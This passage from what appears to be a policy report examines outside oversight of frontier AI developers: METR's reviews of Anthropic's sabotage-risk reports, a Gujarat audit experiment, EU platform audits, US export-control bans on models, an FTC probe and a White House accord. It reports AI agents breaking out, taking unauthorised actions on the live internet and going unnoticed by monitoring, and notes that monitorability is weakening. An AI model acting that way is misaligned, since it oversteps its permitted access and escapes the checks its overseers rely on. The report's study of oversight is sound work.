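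The January break-in also shows that a reviewer who depends on what a company knows about its own model will miss what the company has overlooked. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 in March, but Anthropic did not discover the break-in until August. Evaluators with access to the underlying records could search them themselves, although six people would need automated tools to get through hundreds of millions of records.

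METR also could not rule out deliberate deception. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts so that METR could check whether the public version left out anything important. But METR acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. That limitation is typical of the lowest assurance level described in the previous section.

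METR's reviews have one advantage over the audits Illinois will require. An Illinois auditor will mainly check whether a developer followed its own framework, while METR asked whether the evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. METR could therefore criticise an argument even if the company had followed every procedure it had promised. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers cannot repeat METR's November assessment while most of its best evidence is secret.

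### What happened after the criticism

METR cannot order Anthropic to do anything, but its earlier reviews led to some corrections. During the reviews of the two reports on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR revised text, and METR expected similar changes in the public versions. Such corrections are easy for a company to make, and refusing would be embarrassing.

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The better access announced on 15 October came five days before METR's criticism of the misalignment argument appeared, so it was not a public response to that criticism.

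On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the early warning threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not go as far as accepting METR's suggestion that the July models might already have crossed the threshold. The timing suggests that METR may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic could have reached it anyway.

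Anthropic had also changed the wording of the threshold in the August report. thezvi expects developers to revise a threshold or find a way around it when a model crosses it without obvious harm. An outside reviewer can criticise such a change but cannot prevent it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, could have requested an external review of the August report but, according to thezvi, had not.

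With no regulator involved, the main consequence of a bad review is damage to the company's reputation. The invented firm would gain 200 million and risk 400 million in reputational damage, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 50 percent to deter it, compared with 20 percent under the EU's maximum fine. A firm that expected a bad review could also reduce the chance of exposure by refusing the reviewer access.

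A regulator could still use METR's findings as a lead. For example, California's attorney general could demand the redacted evidence and examine whether Anthropic made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith, and METR's view that a breach of the threshold was "plausible" would not prove that Anthropic misled anyone.

### OpenAI's outside report and Britain's AI Security Institute

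METR and Redwood Research published a report on OpenAI's July break-in at about the same time as OpenAI published its own, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). Their report covered one week of the agents' activity and, unlike METR's reviews of Anthropic, did not assess whether the company's overall argument for safety was sound.

METR has also tried assessing several companies in the same way. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could operate without authorisation. METR said the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A shared assessment makes it easier to compare developers, but only those that agree to take part.

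Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, so it does not depend on developers for funding. It tests models before release, but developers supply them voluntarily and it has no enforcement powers. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas in Anthropic's own incidents the access was a mistake. Anthropic said it would analyse the incidents and planned to have METR review them independently.

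The institute's tests can also reveal problems that affect the whole industry. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. If that continues, developers will find it harder to argue, as Anthropic did in August, that monitoring would catch a model planning something catastrophic.

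## Auditors paid by the companies they audit: evidence from India and from EU platform law

An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to report few problems, because the company can hire someone else next year. Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and the EU already has such a system for large online platforms. The most direct evidence of how much this arrangement distorts audits comes from an experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

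### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. The factory hires an audit firm, which visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

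Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. They picked about half at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010, while the rest kept the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

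- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which factories the colleges would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

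Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced re-checks at factories under the old rules, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at 408 of the factories.

### How much the auditors misreported

The legal limit for dust from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded it, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit for 73 percent of factories, compared with 19 percent in the re-checks. A reading just under the limit lets a factory pass and probably attracts less attention than an implausibly low one.

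Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed that a factory complied. The new rules cut that rate by about 80 percent. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still placed 39 percent of chimney readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time. These firms reported more pollution at factories under the new rules, which changed who hired the auditor and whether anyone would check its work. The improvement therefore did not come simply from more honest firms joining the experiment.

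### What the factories did

Factories under the new rules reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread around their average). The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

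The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because most of the reduction in pollution came from factories far above it. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. When a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, over 70 percent of the regulator's actions were closure notices or orders to cut off its power. For factories less than 50 percent over the limit, the figure was under 10 percent. In the deterrence formula, honest audits raised p for every factory, but only those facing a large F had much reason to respond.

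The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform costs $1,300 per factory and brings benefits of $7,300. They measured the effects for only two years and warn that the re-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Why the experiment cannot isolate one reform

Every factory in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or re-checks would achieve alone. The sample had too few factories to test each part separately, and the researchers expected some parts to fail without the others.

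Suppose, for example, that an auditor makes a profit of 200,000 a year from a client and will keep that client for five more years unless it reports a violation. Reporting one would therefore cost the auditor 1 million. If a re-check has a one-in-five chance of exposing a false report, the penalty for lying must exceed 5 million to deter it. If a regulator assigns the auditors, an honest report no longer loses the client, and a much smaller penalty may be enough. But without re-checks, an assigned auditor could skip the measurements and still keep the fee.

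The evidence on two of the parts is weaker because neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have contributed. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, relative to its earlier trend, when pay for accuracy began. Audit firms whose work had recently been re-checked also reported more accurately at factories under the old rules. The researchers doubt that higher fees alone would have helped, because an unsupervised auditor could keep the money or pass some of it back to the client.

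### Why more inspections achieved less

The same economists tested whether the regulator could solve the problem by sending its own inspectors more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Pande, 2014), a summary of an early version of that study, reports that the experiment more than doubled a treated factory's chance of an inspection, and also its chance of a citation for breaking the rules. But in the published version, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found that compliance rose only slightly.

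The extra inspections went to factories at random, while the regulator normally concentrated on the factories it suspected of polluting most. Half the factories received less than one ordinary inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. The 2018 paper estimates that the regulator's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. But the regulator had poor information about which factories polluted most, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

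In the two studies, random selection worked better for re-checking auditors than for inspecting factories. Random re-checks helped because every auditor had to expect one, whereas inspectors assigned at random spent much of their time at factories with few violations or little risk of a penalty. An AI regulator with a small staff could re-check auditors at random and send its own investigators where the evidence suggests the most serious violations.

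### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026) describes this threshold as a test of size, not a finding of wrongdoing. Under Article 37, each of these services must hire and pay an independent auditor every year.

The audit covers the service's duties under the act, such as handling reports of illegal content, labelling advertisements and protecting children. It also covers Articles 34 and 35, which require the company to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to public health, elections and fundamental rights. The company must give the auditor all relevant data. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and must recommend improvements unless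 the opinion is fully positive. The company publishes the audit and its response.

The EU's rules call for "reasonable" assurance, the higher of the two levels that financial auditors use. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work outside financial statements. Its methods include reading documents, interviewing managers, watching a procedure and repeating it. The EU's rules require relevant, sufficient and reliable evidence but don't specify how much is enough.

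This audit system now covers a foundation model product, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Services that joined the list in 2024 generally published their first audits in 2025, so ChatGPT's first audit will probably appear in 2027. It will check OpenAI's compliance with the Digital Services Act, not the AI Act.

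### How often auditors found a breach

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, published in late 2024 (Albert, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, 2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the 23 reports published a year later. In the second round, 19 services received a negative overall opinion, but only 6 percent of opinions on individual duties were negative, down from 11 percent in the first round. Failing a single duty often seems to have been enough for a negative overall opinion.

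The results for individual duties in the second round reveal more:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly tell people what the service decided about content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Keep the documents behind the risk assessment | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

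Auditors reported failures by the companies that paid them, most often where they could check a message and its timing against a fairly specific rule. For the broad duties on systemic risk, they mostly chose "positive with comments" or gave no conclusion.

KPMG, which is one of the auditors, describes the overall trend as a steady improvement. The figures could mean that platforms fixed problems or that auditors became more lenient. In Gujarat, auditors under the old rules reported that 83 percent of readings met the limits, which would have looked reassuring without the re-checks. The published results for platforms have no comparable independent measurement.

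### How auditors reached their opinions

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, read most of the first reports and found that auditors were reluctant to say what the law required. EY agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Where the act used a vague word such as "promptly", EY quoted the law and Meta's own definition, if there was one. EY could therefore confirm that Facebook met a standard Facebook had chosen. The audit did at least make some of those standards public. For example, Facebook treated 72 hours as "timely" when handling complaints.

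Solarova and colleagues compared how four of these reports dealt with the same three sets of duties. One duty bans advertising based on personal profiles when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a child:

- For Facebook and Instagram, EY accepted the age that users had stated.
- For YouTube, EY said it had checked that the service classified minors "with reasonable accuracy", but published neither a method nor an error rate.

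The study also found that a platform could get a worse result when its auditor admitted uncertainty. KPMG gave TikTok a negative conclusion, writing that it could not verify how the recommendation controls had worked throughout the year because the system had changed too often. EY gave YouTube a positive conclusion after inspecting recommendations before and after a change of settings, without measuring how much difference the settings made. A reader comparing the opinions might conclude that YouTube complied better, when KPMG may simply have demanded more evidence.

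The researchers saw only the public reports, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. But in several of the public reports, the auditors also limit what they claim to have checked. Holznagel quoted EY's statement that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" at YouTube, and found similar wording in reports by KPMG and Deloitte. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which studied the audits of recommendation systems, concluded that without clear standards an audit's effectiveness depends on which firm does it.

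Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test a platform's behaviour directly by creating simulated users and recording what it shows them. Such a test could reveal whether accounts that behave like children's receive targeted advertisements, regardless of what the company promises in its documents. It can find failures but, as with queries to a foundation model, cannot prove that there are none.

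### X replaces a critical auditor

In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on the main systemic-risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating those services. An industry group whose members include EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO had advised auditors to withhold an opinion in many such cases, saying the Commission might have evidence the auditor had not seen. Albert thinks the firms also feared liability if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that explicitly allows auditors to skip these duties, and points out that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully.

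FTI Consulting, which audited the social network X, gave opinions despite the Commission's investigation. It was the only auditor in that round to give negative opinions on systemic-risk duties. Among other failings, X could not produce the assessment it said it had made of risks from its use of data. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on the systemic-risk duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required.

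For the second round, X hired BDO, which gave no conclusions on the duties under investigation. Of the 19 original services, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. The switch does not prove that X was punishing FTI, since companies can have good reasons to change auditors and some other audit systems require it. But X did replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one, and other auditors could infer that criticism may lose them clients.

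A third round of audits appeared in late 2026. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) call the documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". They built a searchable library so that outsiders could compare them.

### What carries over to foundation models

An AI auditor that hopes to keep its client faces the same pressure as the auditors in Gujarat, even under the Illinois rules on fees. Gujarat's experience also suggests that the threat of losing a licence does little if nobody checks the auditor's work.

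Even honest audits may change little if the penalties are small. Factories slightly over the limit barely reacted to better auditing, because they had little to fear from the regulator. A large AI developer may react similarly to audits under the Illinois law, unless it worries more about its reputation.

The biggest difference is measurement. A chimney's emissions have a numerical limit, and a second team can measure the same pollutant with the same equipment. The risk that a model will help someone build a weapon has no agreed unit, so two competent and honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions, and a re-check could not establish that either had lied. The European think tank interface is sceptical of numerical scores for the probability and severity of systemic risks on platforms. It recommends standard descriptions of how harm could happen, which would at least let readers compare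 audits.

Many narrower questions about a developer can be checked. A second auditor can establish whether the developer ran the tests it promised, reported every result and gave the right people authority to stop a release. It can also repeat a test and compare the scores. This could be easier than re-measuring a factory's emissions, which vary from day to day, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model. The second auditor would still have to confirm that the copy is the model the developer used.

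In Gujarat, factories under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. A developer with notice of an audit can likewise tighten its monitoring for a few weeks, so some checks need to be unannounced.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

A regulator could draw each developer's auditor at random from an accredited list, so that no developer could replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one. The main objection is that too few firms are qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. With only a handful of AI specialists to draw from, a regulator might assign a biology expert to a developer whose main problem is computer security. Teams made up of several organisations would help. Developers may also object to showing their secrets to a firm they did not choose. The regulator could let them challenge an auditor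 over a specific conflict of interest, much as the European Commission allows for its own outside experts.

Developers could pay into a common fund, like the one that paid the factories' auditors. The industry would still bear the cost, but no company could bargain over an individual audit. However, a fixed fee rewards an auditor for doing as little as possible, and a regulator would struggle to set the right fee because models and companies differ so much. A developer could also reward a lenient auditor with a separate consulting contract. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people observe a waiting period when they move between a developer and an auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors.

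### Rotation, re-checks and liability

Compulsory rotation limits how long an auditor can depend on one client and brings in a new auditor to check the work. In Gujarat, however, a three-year limit did not stop widespread false reporting, probably because a firm known for leniency could always find other clients. Rotation also replaces auditors who have learned how a client works. An auditor may need months to understand a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where learning about a client is expensive. A fixed term of several years, during which the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, would protect a critical auditor better than rotation alone.

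Re-checks probably matter most, since without them a regulator cannot tell whether a report is accurate or slanted in the developer's favor. With only a few large developers, re-checking one whole audit in five would cover about one company a year. A regulator could instead repeat a random sample of tests and document checks from every audit. This would require a second team with the same access, which would double the number of people who could leak the developer's secrets.

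A regulator could check audit judgements that are hard to repeat by planting a known flaw and seeing whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal. Researchers have already tested audit teams on a model with a hidden objective, so the method is feasible for AI. It would measure how well auditors find the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant, which may not be the dangerous ones. An auditor who recognised the test could also report the planted flaw and omit a real one.

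Auditors could also face fines, lawsuits or the loss of their licence for careless or false reports, so losing the client would not be their only risk. But fear of liability may be one reason platform auditors declined to give opinions on the duties under investigation, so harsher penalties could produce vaguer audits. Small nonprofit evaluators might also leave the field, and large accounting firms with less technical skill could replace them. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice, but AI auditing has little established best practice so far.

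## The US federal government: export controls used to withdraw models

No federal statute requires developers of foundation models to test them or hire an auditor. But in June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in a single evening, using export control law, which was written for goods and technology that leave the country. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of its new model at the government's request.

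### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register. It gave several agencies 60 days to create two things. One was a classified set of tests for hacking ability, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The other was a voluntary framework under which developers could:

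- ask whether a model they were still developing was covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days come before a limited release to partners, so the public might wait longer. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order's definition of a covered model depends only on hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

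The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An analysis in Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order anyway. The order relies on no statute that would allow compulsory licences, and the analysis predicts that courts would quickly stop an attempt to impose them without one.

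### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, released three days earlier. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises developers to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. A developer usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Switching off the models for all customers was presumably the only sure way to comply that night.

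Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block an unsafe model, but it wanted a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

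While the ban was still in force, OpenAI confirmed that its GPT-5.6 models would go first to a few organisations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes this to pressure from the administration. The arrangement resembled the order's plan for trusted partners, although the agencies still had more than a month to write the framework. OpenAI released the full model in July. The government does not seem to have formally ordered OpenAI to do this, but the company had just seen what could happen to a developer that released a model against the government's wishes.

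### How an export control can stop a model

The legal basis for the ban was almost certainly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control exports of items that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the detailed rules, and a company needs a licence from the bureau to export a controlled item. Lutnick used terms from those rules when he ended the ban. He cited the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that a product reaches a prohibited user or use. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his post announcing that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any "export, reexport, or in-country transfer, including deemed export".

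A deemed export occurs when a company reveals controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules treat this as an export to that person's country. They do not count permanent residents as foreign nationals. The table shows how the rules apply to a model whose weights the bureau has decided to control.

| Situation | Is it an export? |
|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to a server abroad | Yes |
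| A foreign engineer in California studies the controlled technology | Yes, a deemed export |
| A customer in Paris sends the model a question and receives an answer | Unclear |
| A foreign student in Boston does the same | Unclear |

The government's legal case looks weakest in the last two situations, which cover most ordinary use of a model. The weights stay on the developer's server, and the customer receives only an answer. In 2009 the bureau advised that a company offering computing power over the internet was not exporting anything merely by providing that service. The government could reply that some answers, such as working code for an attack, are themselves controlled technology. That argument would be harder to make about the great majority of answers, which contain no such material.

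The bureau can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule or holding a hearing. In August 2022 it used such a letter to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. The June letter to Anthropic seems to have been the same type. A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence or, within 45 days, appeal to a senior official in the same department. The restriction normally stays in force during the appeal.

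Both the company and its managers can be punished for disobeying. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, whereas none of the state laws on foundation models includes prison terms for executives. The civil penalty for each violation is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

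### What a court could review

Companies usually challenge a federal agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge strike down a decision that is arbitrary or poorly reasoned. The Export Control Reform Act exempts export decisions from that kind of review. A developer can still argue that the department went beyond its legal powers or violated the Constitution.

The first argument rarely succeeds. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend export restrictions on Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, because the company had not shown that the department violated a clear command in the statute. A developer might have a better chance, since it could argue that answering a question over the internet is not an export. It could also argue that the ban unconstitutionally restricts speech. In disputes about encryption software around 2000, some courts gave computer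 code a degree of protection as speech, but it is uncertain how far that protection would extend to a model's answers. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

The EU's staged procedure gives developers much more protection. Even an urgent interim order requires evidence that points to a breach of the AI Act, whereas the Commerce Department did not have to identify any rule that Anthropic had broken.

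The American procedure is much faster, however. The Commission took almost two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act, while the Commerce Department imposed and lifted its ban in less than three weeks. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, speed may matter more than anything else. Export controls might also cover a model that a developer uses only internally, if foreign employees have access to the underlying technology, whereas it is unclear whether the EU's rules apply to such a model. But because the American procedure is so fast, a mistaken ban could do all its damage before anyone outside the department had examined the evidence.

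### A withdrawal compared with a fine

The hypothetical firm from earlier sections has a turnover of 20 billion. If half of that came from the withdrawn models, and customers bought nothing else from the firm in the meantime, 18 days off the market would cost it about 490 million in sales. That is not far below the EU's maximum fine of 600 million, although lost sales are not all lost profit. The penalties in the California, New York and Illinois laws are far smaller than either.

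But a large loss deters carelessness only if careful firms are less likely to suffer it. Let F be the cost of a withdrawal, G the gain from skipping safety tests, p₁ the chance of a withdrawal for a firm that skips them, and p₀ the chance for a firm that does them properly. The threat then makes a firm do the tests only if

(p₁ − p₀) × F > G.

If a firm gains 200 million by skipping careful tests and loses 490 million when its model is withdrawn, testing is worthwhile only if skipping the tests raises the chance of withdrawal by more than 41 percentage points. Suppose the government would withdraw half of all carelessly tested models but also 30 percent of carefully tested ones, because it judges them mainly on how well they can hack. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of withdrawal by 20 points and the expected loss by 98 million, so the firm still does better by skipping them. In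 a system that punishes only proven breaches, the chance that a carefully tested model is withdrawn, p₀, should be close to zero.

A developer also has to know what would lower its risk of a ban. If it doesn't, it may make its models worse at hacking, which might reduce the danger. But it may instead do nothing, or build better relations with officials, which would not reduce the danger.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

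Critics on both the left and the right have described the result as a licensing system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the political right, published *What Should Be Done* (2026) on 26 June. Its author had predicted such a system when Trump signed the order, and the post cites the ban on Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. A developer that has watched both events will probably ask for permission before its next major release, whatever the order says about licences.

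The administration maintains that it is not regulating AI. On 29 September the vice president praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The government can also point out that the ban rested on a separate statute, concerned two models and ended once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. That legal distinction is reasonable, and it means most developers still don't need approval to release a model. The distinction is less convincing for the few companies whose models score highest at hacking, because the government has now intervened against two of them.

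The companies have less certainty than they would under a licensing law, which would normally set out who must apply, what they must prove, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. A developer with a licence could release its model with some confidence. Under the June order, a developer can give the government its full 30 days of access and still face an export ban the next day, because the order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court.

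### The complaint about secret criteria

According to the Center for American Progress, officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but declined to publish it. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it. The threshold for a covered model depends on classified tests, and the order requires officials to share results with developers only "as appropriate". Engineers without a security clearance may therefore be unable to learn what their model has to pass.

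Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained to Politico of an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for deciding what gets approved, according to PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, arguing that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they would need to judge them.

The government has good reason to keep some of this secret, since developers could train their models to pass a known test and a published list of attacks would help criminals. But it could keep the test questions classified and still publish the level of ability that triggers a review, the safeguards needed to pass and how long the review will take. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat rival companies alike.

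Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the government's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" that creates major uncertainty for the industry. Stratfor says the limits could also slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals sell models abroad. A foreign company that lost access to Fable overnight has a reason to keep a second supplier, even if it thinks the ban was justified.

### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

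The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also part of the Commerce Department, tests leading models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have given it access since 2024, and many other leading developers later joined them, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. CAISI cannot demand a model, fine a developer or delay a release. Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it can produce evidence only if the developer consents.

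The James Madison Institute regards this as a strength. It argues that the government can protect the public through voluntary tests, without powers that officials could abuse to extract political concessions, such as changes to how a model answers questions about federal policy. But in June the government used compulsory powers despite Anthropic's long cooperation with CAISI, which weakens that argument. A developer might conclude that early access lets officials raise concerns privately, or it might equally fear that test results will become grounds for a ban.

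The June order let the NSA decide which models are covered and gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. The NSA knows far more about hacking than most agencies do, but it also publishes much less about its methods, so outside researchers will find its conclusions harder to check than those of a civilian laboratory.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It had opened the inquiry during the summer and was looking for unfair or deceptive conduct, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises reports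 by CBS and ABC. The agency has not disclosed which conduct it is examining.

The FTC Act lets the agency challenge deceptive claims and unfair practices without a statute about AI. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

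For a deception case, the FTC could compare a developer's public statements about safety with its internal records. According to Duball, The New York Times has seen company emails in which OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing, and it reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face attack. The FTC would still have to show that the public statements mattered to customers, and many people who pay for a chatbot have probably never read about how its developer runs internal tests. The unfairness rule may suit the break-ins better, because people whose personal data an escaped agent reaches may not be the developer's customers and so had no way to avoid the injury.

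The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and answer questions, and a court can enforce its demands. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency expected to send such demands within weeks and that its inquiry included METR. METR may hold evidence that was removed from its published work by developers, which would make it a useful witness. But developers may share less with outside reviewers if they expect the material to end up with a regulator.

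The FTC usually cannot impose a civil penalty for a first act of deception. It first obtains an order that tells the company to change its conduct, and the company then risks a penalty of roughly $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook, for example, accepted a privacy order in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it. At $50,000 each, 4,000 violations would cancel the invented firm's gain of $200 million, and a company with millions of users can reach that number quickly.

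Such an order can also require regular outside assessments. Facebook had to hire an assessor for its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC found the programme effective for the period to early 2017, even though the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users in the years before. A similar order against an AI developer would make audits a federal requirement for that company, but the company would pay the auditor, as Facebook did.

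### The September accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) The accord calls on each company to create four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems;
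- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them as well;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The structure is sensible. OpenAI's monitoring missed its agents' behaviour for about two months, and a second team assigned to test that monitoring might have found the gap earlier. The audit would also examine whether controls work, whereas the yearly audit in Illinois mainly examines whether the company followed its own framework.

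The commitments leave out almost everything a regulator would need to enforce them. Each company can choose its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's board. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that Chris Lehane of OpenAI acknowledged the companies would have to make the commitments more specific. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated the first version before the meeting, so Meta largely wrote the commitments that all six companies made.

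The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. He argued that the models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily, which is fair, but the accord also relies on an outside auditor to examine them. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI. The June order likewise tells prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. A developer whose agents escape by accident lacks the criminal intent that such a case normally requires.

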